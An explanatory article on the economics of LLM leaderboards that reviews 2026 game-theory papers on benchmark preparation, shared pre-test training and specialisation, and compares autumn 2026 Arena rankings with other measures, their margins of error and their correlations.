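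The score rises with both quality and preparation. If R is the reward for a given place and c(e) is the cost of effort e, developer i's payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

Preparation has no value to users in this game, and it is worth something to a developer only if it changes the model's rank.

Suppose developer A's model starts 2 points ahead of developer B's, each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $6 million more than second. B can take the lead for slightly more than $2 million. A can retake it by spending a little, and both can keep raising their budgets until A is spending $4 million. B would then need to spend more than $6 million to pass A, which is more than the gain from first place, so B does better to spend nothing. But if B spends nothing, A has no reason to spend anything either, and once A stops, B can again take the lead for slightly more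 than $2 million. No pair of budgets is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own.

Chen and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium exists if any developer can overtake the model directly above it for less than the extra reward:

$$c(e_r^{\text{overtake}}) < R_{r-1} - R_r$$

If nobody can, then in the only equilibrium no developer prepares for the test and the models rank in order of quality. But the competition may never reach that equilibrium, in which case the order at any moment may reflect who prepared most recently.

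The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* goes further and says that current benchmarks allow no equilibrium. Supporting that claim would require showing that real rewards exceed real costs, but the researchers have no data on rewards. In two places, the paper also attributes the problem to small differences in reward, although its theorem shows that large differences cause it.

The condition is easiest to meet when models' scores are close, as they are near the top of Arena's ranking. The pressure also depends on where the reward jumps. If only first place makes the news, the pressure is on the models competing for first, but if buyers test the five highest-ranked models, it is on those competing for fifth.

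### Tuning every model before the test

The proposed remedy is for the designer to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) introduced the method because benchmarks often rank models differently. Co-author Guanhua Zhang (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 between benchmarks, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks with that correlation put roughly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. The shared training made the rankings more consistent.

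The common training also changes developers' incentives. It gives every model the easy gains, and each further round of training helps less than the one before, so overtaking a rival takes much more work.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, using size as a stand-in for quality. The task was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. When the models were not first given common training, 18 extra training steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking. After every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps.

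The second figure is much less certain. The researchers ran at most 3,000 steps and extended the fitted curves to a run 128 times as long. They also used a method that trains only a small set of added weights, so a developer with better data or methods might overtake a rival sooner.

How much common training is enough depends on how quickly the models learn. In one example, a developer is about 14 steps behind its rival and would do the equivalent of 1,000 steps of training to pass it. About four steps of common training would deter it, because the rival's stronger model learns roughly three times as fast. If both models learned equally fast, the same formula gives about 73 steps. Leading models from different companies probably learn at more similar speeds than five sizes of one model do.

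### Whether Arena could use the remedy

Arena could apply this method to open-weight models by training each one on the same set of past votes. But it can't train a closed model unless the developer provides the weights or a way to adjust them.

Even with access, Arena would repeat the Llama 4 episode with every entry, because visitors would be voting on a model nobody can use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing models as they are is still useful for judging "deployment-ready performance", which is what someone choosing a chatbot needs to know. Their method measures what a model could do after further training, which matters more to a company that plans to adapt one.

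It is also harder on Arena to distinguish test preparation from general improvement. Learning the format of a pronoun test has little use elsewhere, but a model trained on votes may learn to explain things more clearly as well as to use more bold text. Cohere's experiment with fine-tuning on Arena data couldn't separate these effects, and giving every model the same training would teach each one some of both.

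A newer version of the method doesn't need a separate training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses one example from the benchmark and then lets the model practise on the test questions. This made the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems more alike. However, anyone using the method must still be able to train each model, and answers in open-ended conversations are harder to check than answers to mathematics problems.

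The most practical use would be a second table showing open-weight models' scores before and after they all receive the same training. A model that gained little would probably have had similar training already. The table would be expensive because Arena would need to collect separate votes for each trained version.

### Dividing effort among skills

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that effort makes models better. Each of N developers divides its effort x among skills such as coding, mathematics and writing. The result is an ability θ in each skill. Developer i's payoff is its average win rate minus the cost of its effort:

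$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}) \;-\; c\Big(\sum_k x_{ik}\Big)$$

The function σ turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and w is the weight of each skill. On Arena, the weights depend largely on what users ask. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats the choice of weights, when a designer can make it, as a contract problem. The best weights maximise the social value of the improvements minus the developer's costs, including the cost of bearing risk.

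Because these developers care about win rate, their reward doesn't jump when they overtake a rival. An equilibrium therefore exists if the returns to effort diminish fast enough. It can disappear if comparisons are sensitive to tiny differences in ability, because a slight lead then wins almost every battle, much as a slight lead wins the whole reward in Chen and colleagues' game.

If all developers turn effort into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical skills. If their methods are nearly the same and the equilibrium is stable, their models will be nearly the same. Developers can specialise when each is better at improving a different skill. But different methods don't guarantee different models. In one of the paper's examples, two developers each put all their effort into a different activity, and both end up strong in the same skill,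 which decides 65% of the outcome.

### Two developers with opposite strengths

In a simpler example, two skills count equally. Developer 1 is four times as productive at the first skill as at the second, and developer 2 is the reverse. With one unit of effort costing 1/18, their abilities are

$$\theta_1 = \big(\ln(1+x_1),\ \tfrac14\ln(1+x_2)\big), \qquad \theta_2 = \big(\tfrac14\ln(1+x_1),\ \ln(1+x_2)\big)$$

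where each developer chooses its own x₁ and x₂. Suppose each puts one unit into its own strength. Developer 1 then has an ability of ln 2, or 0.69, in the first skill and zero in the second, and developer 2 has the opposite. Each wins two-thirds of the battles in its strong skill and one-third in the other.

The table shows what happens if developer 1 changes its effort while developer 2 keeps to its choice.

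| Developer 1's effort (first skill, second skill) | Win rate, first skill | Win rate, second skill | Overall win rate | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 0** | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 5.6 | **44.4** |
| 0, 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 0 | 41.7 |
| 2, 0 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 | 43.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 47.8% | 5.6 | 42.3 |
| 0, 1 | 50.0% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 5.6 | 38.1 |
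| 1, 1 | 66.7% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 11.1 | 40.9 |

None of these changes makes Developer 1 better off, and we can confirm with calculus that no other change would. At one unit, more effort on the first skill raises the win rate at a rate of 1/18, and the penalty for effort rises at the same rate. Effort on the second skill would raise the win rate only half as fast. Developer 2 is in the same position with the skills reversed, so neither developer gains by changing.

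These developers specialise because each is more productive at one skill than the other. Voters give them no reason to specialise, since a small improvement in either skill would win the same number of extra battles. If each developer became more than half as productive at its weaker skill as at its stronger one, both would start investing in both skills.

Both developers still win exactly half their battles, as they would if neither had spent anything, but users get two better models.

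### What happened on Arena and OpenRouter

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in Arena's published scores from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight prompt categories that were available throughout. They also examined usage from January 2025 to September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

Developers had different strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and for differences between categories, the researchers found that two developers' profiles of strengths and weaknesses were on average no more alike than randomly shuffled ones. But Google and Meta were both relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both relatively strong in following instructions and answering longer questions.

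Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of its expected score in every quarter. Almost none would do so if each quarter were an independent coin toss, but the quarters may not be independent, since a developer may keep the same leading model for several of them. Overall, the gaps between actual and expected scores grew and then shrank.

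The study also reports that developers improved faster in categories where they lagged. It covers 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new highest-rated model. If the old model was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, the new one gained an extra 4.8 points there (95% interval about 2.5 to 7.1).

Luck can create the same pattern, because a model with an unlucky low score appears to lag and its successor then appears to improve. The researchers corrected for this, and the result barely changed. In a separate check with 116,257 battles, chance alone produced an apparent gain of about 1 point for every 10.

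The method is still biased in another way, because it compares each model with its own developer's average in that category, and there are only about nine new models per developer. With so few, a score that drifted at random would seem to recover by roughly 3 points for every 10, according to a standard approximation. The 4.8 is therefore much weaker evidence of catching up than it appears.

It is also doubtful that rivals drove the improvement. When the researchers separated a model's own weakness from its best rival's strength, they found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a better successor. Developers may simply have fixed their models' worst weaknesses, as they might have done without a ranking.

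The evidence that the top has become more crowded is stronger.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leader and 10th place | July 2024 to September 2026 | down 53% |
| Gap between the leader and 20th place | July 2024 to September 2026 | down 61% |
| Gap between the leader and 50th place | July 2024 to September 2026 | down 66% |
| Developers within 100 points of the leader | July 2024 to September 2026 | 2.4 times as many |
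| Effective number of models in use on OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times as many |
| Effective number of developers in use on OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2.7 times as many |

Some of the narrowing would happen on any growing leaderboard, since more entries leave smaller gaps between ranks. The number of developers shows that companies entering multiple models don't explain all of it.

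The effective number of models reflects how evenly use is spread. It is four if four models each have a quarter of the traffic, but about two if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. So OpenRouter's customers have spread their use more widely as the top models have become closer in score.

Models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70% of OpenRouter's traffic. This shows only a weak link between traffic and rank, because the range is wide. The leader would beat a model 150 points behind about 70% of the time, and the range includes far more than the top 20 models. OpenRouter also handles only part of the world's AI use, and software chooses the model for some of its requests.

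None of this shows that Arena caused the changes. Raman and colleagues assume only that developers want their models to beat rivals' models, not that they target a public leaderboard. Customers could create the same incentive, and shared research methods could bring scores together without that incentive. A better test would check whether developers' later models changed when Arena changed what it rewarded, such as by introducing a new category.

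### Rewarding better wins

In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) ask which models would best serve people who use several and choose one for each task. Such users gain from specialized models. Donahue and Raghavan note that Arena's Max, which combines several models' responses, outscored every individual model.

In the paper's basic game, a developer divides a fixed amount of quality among tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, and users already have a model with a quality of 5 in each. A newcomer has 12 points to divide between the tasks. Users usually pick the better model but sometimes make mistakes. The paper gives the win rates below, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

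| Newcomer's quality in the two tasks | Average win rate | Total value to users | Average weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 | 6.0 |

Users got a value of 10 before the newcomer arrived. The specialist helps them far more than the generalist does, but a developer that wants to win often will build the generalist, because winning one task by a huge margin still counts as one win. With only 8 points of quality to allocate, the newcomer would do better to specialise, winning 48% of the time instead of 27%. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a developer with enough quality to allocate will always equalise its win rate across tasks.

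Their alternative, the weighted win rate, multiplies each win by the value of the answer. This weighting makes the specialist more attractive to the developer as well as to users. Arena could apply it by asking voters to rate their chosen answer from one to five stars.

The researchers acknowledge that this would be difficult. Preference arenas use comparisons because people are bad at scoring quality consistently. A dishonest voter could also give a favourite model five stars every time.

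The weighted rule doesn't always help users either. If one model has a quality of 5 and a weaker one improves from 1 to 4, the average value users get falls from 4.9 to 4.7, because users mistake the weaker model for the better one more often. The weighted rule would still reward that improvement. The researchers prove that when two developers make small changes, the weighted rule can do worse than the ordinary one only if one developer's improvements would harm users in both tasks being compared.

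Specialisation was much milder in a test with real scores. Donahue and Raghavan used a benchmark with 13 tasks, each scored out of 10, and added a hypothetical strong model to the three weakest real ones. To maximise its win rate, the new model would score between about 6 and 10 on every task. Under the weighted rule, it would score 10 on 12 tasks and zero on the other. They chose the new model's total quality to illustrate their theory, so the result is an example of what can happen and may not be typical.

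### Where the papers disagree

Chen and colleagues and Raman and colleagues disagree most sharply about what a higher score means. Chen's team argues that preparation raises the score without improving the model, while Raman's team argues that effort raises the score by improving the model. The Arena data can't be used to settle the question, because Raman's team measured ability by Arena scores. If a developer closed a gap in creative writing by training on voters' taste for long answers, Raman's team would record that as a gain in ability.

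Chen and Raman also disagree about whether competition settles down. Chen assumes that developers want a higher rank, in which case they may keep trying to overtake each other. Raman assumes that they want a higher win rate, in which case they can reach a stable balance. Developers probably care about both, since first place brings publicity and a better model brings customers even if it ranks fourth.

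Donahue and Raghavan expect win rates to make strong developers more alike, whereas Raman and colleagues think this depends on whether developers are good at different things. The differences between developers on Arena have lasted, which supports Raman and colleagues, but they have recently shrunk, as Donahue and Raghavan would predict. The two theories are partly compatible, because Donahue and Raghavan assume that every developer can improve at any task equally easily, which removes the advantages that keep developers different in Raman and colleagues' model.

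Replacing the win rate could also make some kinds of gaming easier. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on directly to put its model first among 4,507. The median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by average win rate, but 13 when they were ranked by average score. A few huge gains can raise an average score a lot, while a win rate counts each victory once, by whatever margin. Donahue and Raghavan want to change this because it gives developers too little reason to excel at one thing. Gordienko's team studied fixed tests, so their figures don't measure how easily someone could game star ratings on Arena.

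## The Arena ranking beside other measures in autumn 2026

The top model in Arena's text ranking changed at least three times between early September and the end of October 2026. The leading models' scores were often too close for the votes to show which was better, and the same models ranked in a different order on measures of other kinds of work.

### The first ten in September

In the week ending 6 September, Claude Fable 5 led the Arena ranking with 1,507 points (±5), and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505 (±4). These figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of battles. Arena's own page from about the same time showed a 1-point lead.

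Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was tenth with 1,492 points, so Fable 5 would beat it 52.2% of the time. A user who put 100 questions to both would prefer Fable 5's answer about 52 times and Muse Spark's about 48 times.

Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, only eight have clearly separate confidence intervals. Requiring separate intervals is stricter than necessary, because two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. A fairer test compares the gap between two scores with their combined margin, √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the two models' margins. The gap exceeds the combined margin for 14 pairs. This is enough to place Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 above all the models from sixth to tenth place, but not to establish any order among the first five. Claude Fable 5.1, which debuted in third place with 2,906 votes and a margin of 11 points, couldn't be distinguished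 from any of the other nine.

### Google takes the lead

杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1,509 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it within days with 1,525, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed Argon at the end of October. The table shows the standings from IT之家 for the week ending 29 November, with vote counts from two weeks earlier for comparison.

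| Rank | Model | Score | Votes, 15 Nov. | Votes, 29 Nov. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,273 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 20,779 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | – | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 12,696 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 84,109 |
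| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 ± 8 | – | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 64,030 |

The votes put Carbon and Argon above every Anthropic model, but they don't show which of the two is better, because Carbon's 7-point lead is smaller than the combined margin of error of 11 points.

More votes for Argon won't settle which of the two models is better. Even if Argon's score were exact, Carbon's 10-point margin of error would still be larger than the gap between them. Carbon's vote count fell slightly in those two weeks, as did the counts for Fable 5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Arena had evidently stopped collecting votes on these models and was removing a few old votes, probably through its filters. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Carbon on 28 October, shortly before it took first place, Google was offering it only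 to selected users.

The labels need careful reading, because Arena probably gave the same Neon entry two different ones. IT之家 listed it at "High" reasoning effort one week and reported an "xHigh" version as a new entry the next. Between the two reports, the vote count rose only from 5,555 to 5,611, and the model's score on Arena's agent ranking stayed the same to two decimal places.

New models' scores also tend to fall. Neon had 1,518 points on Arena's page of 18 November and 1,512 four days later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell further on WebDev, Arena's ranking for building web pages and applications. It entered in first place in September with 1,797 points, plus or minus 24, and by late November it was sixth with 1,764. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which was already in the table, moved by 1 point over the same period. Luck in choosing which model to publish would produce this pattern, but so would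 stronger opponents or a novelty effect among voters.

### With and without style control

The top three were in the same order with and without style control. Carbon led Argon by 11 points in DeFi Rate's scores for 24 November, which are evidently the unadjusted scores used to settle the bets, and by 7 points in the default table. Those leads correspond to Carbon winning 51.6% and 51.0% of its battles with Argon.

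Style control seems to have mattered much more in August. Kalshi's contract for that month paid out on Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, so that model was first without style control. It was outside the top ten in the default table for the week beginning 31 August, although the same model at a lower effort was ninth. If Arena still listed the maximum-effort version, it was at least 15 points behind Fable 5 with style control, despite being ahead without it. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate of how much voters favour length, answers about a third of a standard deviation longer would be enough to explain a 15-point swing.

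### The same models on other measures

Arena introduces the text ranking with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The other measures in this table assess different things. WebDev also depends on votes. The agent ranking uses signs of success or failure in visitors' own tasks, and Artificial Analysis's index combines nine tests and uses no public votes.

| Measure | Date (2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
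|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text | late Nov. | 1st | 8th | below 15th | 27th |
| Arena WebDev | 29 Nov. | 4th | 1st | 6th | 17th |
| Arena agents | late Nov. | 4th | 1st | 6th | 24th |
| Artificial Analysis index | autumn | 59 points | – | 57 points | – |

The models' effort settings differ slightly between rows, and effort can change a score a lot. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at maximum effort and 43 at low effort, a far larger gap than the one between Astra and Carbon.

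### Claude improved, but not at everyday chat

Anthropic's models show the clearest disagreement. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and no Anthropic model released since then has a text score more than 4 points higher. Opus 4.8, released in May, scores 21 points lower. On WebDev, Fable 5 had 1,629 points in September and Fable 5.2 had 1,822 in late November. That 193-point gap implies that Fable 5.2 would beat Fable 5 in about 75% of battles over web pages, while their text scores imply that it would win 49.7% of battles over everyday chat. The two WebDev scores come from different weeks, but allowing 20 points for drift in the scale still leaves a win rate of 73%.

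Saturation could explain this. If a visitor asks for a polite email to a landlord, several models may write one that can hardly be improved, so the visitor votes almost at random. Prices give this idea some support. According to Arena, the median text task costs 24 cents with Fable 5.2 and about 1 cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet Fable 5.2 is only 4 points ahead. The top ten models also span 77 points on WebDev, compared with 26 on text.

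But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 in 53.6% of text battles. Voters may have preferred its content or its manner, and the scores can't distinguish these. Visitors may also miss real improvements in a chat answer, whereas they can click through a web page before voting. That would narrow the gaps on text just as saturation does. Arena could separate the two explanations by having experts judge a sample of the same battles. The prompts would be too easy if the experts also found the answers equally good, but if they preferred the newer model, voters would be missing real improvements.

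### OpenAI's low places

GPT-6 Astra joined the text ranking on 11 September, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15 on 22 November, so Astra was at least 34 points behind Carbon. On WebDev it was only 5 points behind, well within the margin of error. General weakness therefore can't explain Astra's gap in the text ranking.

Voters' taste appears to affect how OpenAI's models rank. In the November table, a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 was 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 108th and GPT-5 at 113th, both at high reasoning effort, although OpenAI released those two later and built them to solve harder problems. Style control was on, so length and formatting should not account for the difference, but tone might. The comparison is less certain because the older model collected many of its votes against earlier opponents and on a different mix of questions.

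Tests that don't rely on votes can be unstable too. On 3 September Willison quoted Astra's first result on Artificial Analysis's index, which was 5 points behind Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's previous model. Six days later, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and scored 6 points above the previous model.

### Whether Google tuned for the vote

A model trained mainly to win votes would do well on text and worse elsewhere. Argon's results fit that pattern. It is second on text, but 杨 puts it 11th on the agent ranking. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge work, it scored 1,483. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 1,678 on the same test but is 27th on text.

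Google could have got the same results by building a good general chatbot and putting less work into agents. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many variants Google tested privately and whether it trained on Arena's votes. There is less reason to suspect that Carbon was tuned for voters, because it led Artificial Analysis's index in October and came first in four of the nine tests, including one of expert-level questions and one of scientific work. Tuning might still have added a few points to its text score, which would be enough to change the leader.

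Measures of "real work" can also rank the same models differently. Kimi scored 69 points more than Carbon on AA-Briefcase but was 24th on Arena's agent ranking, where Carbon was fourth. A model that writes good reports from a set of documents may not be as good at the varied tasks that Arena's visitors give it.

Google's lead doesn't seem to come from models guessing when they don't know the answer. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and records how often a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5, the highest-ranked Anthropic model, guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Carbon and Argon, the top two models in the text ranking, guessed on 11% and 4%. This doesn't show that voters prefer models that guess less, because everyday prompts may seldom ask for such obscure facts.

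### How closely Arena scores follow other tests

Some apparent disagreements between Arena and other measures fall within the margins of error. On Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 (with an interval of about 152 to 163) and Opus 4.7 scores 156.3 (about 153 to 164). Arena has them in the opposite order, 2 points apart. Neither measure shows which model is better.

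GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, with an interval from 147 to 156 that overlaps Opus 4.6's, but the two models are 105 places apart on Arena at high effort. Many of the entries between them are alternative settings or successive versions of the same models, so the gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality.

AutoBench, in which language models judge one another's answers, put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 first in a run from late 2025, with a score of 4.49. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was third, and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 4.37. In Arena's November table, Gemini 3 Pro was 24th, GPT-5.1 was 79th at high effort, and gpt-oss-120b was 227th. Despite AutoBench's claim that its results agree with the community's view, the agreement is poor for these three models. AI judges have their own preferences, so the disagreement doesn't show that Arena's voters are wrong.

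The correlation of 0.72 that Zilinskas and colleagues found between French voters' unadjusted ranking and Epoch's index describes a group of models with a wide range of ability. Among models that are nearly equal, the same relationship gives a weaker correlation. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of arena scores in the narrower group as a fraction of the full spread, the standard correction is

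$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.72 drops to 0.33 among models whose Arena scores have a third of the original spread, and to about 0.10 among those with a tenth of it. A buyer can therefore expect a model with 1,500 Arena points to do better on benchmarks than one with 1,300, but the difference between Neon's 1,512 and Fable 5.2's 1,502 is almost no help in predicting which would do better.
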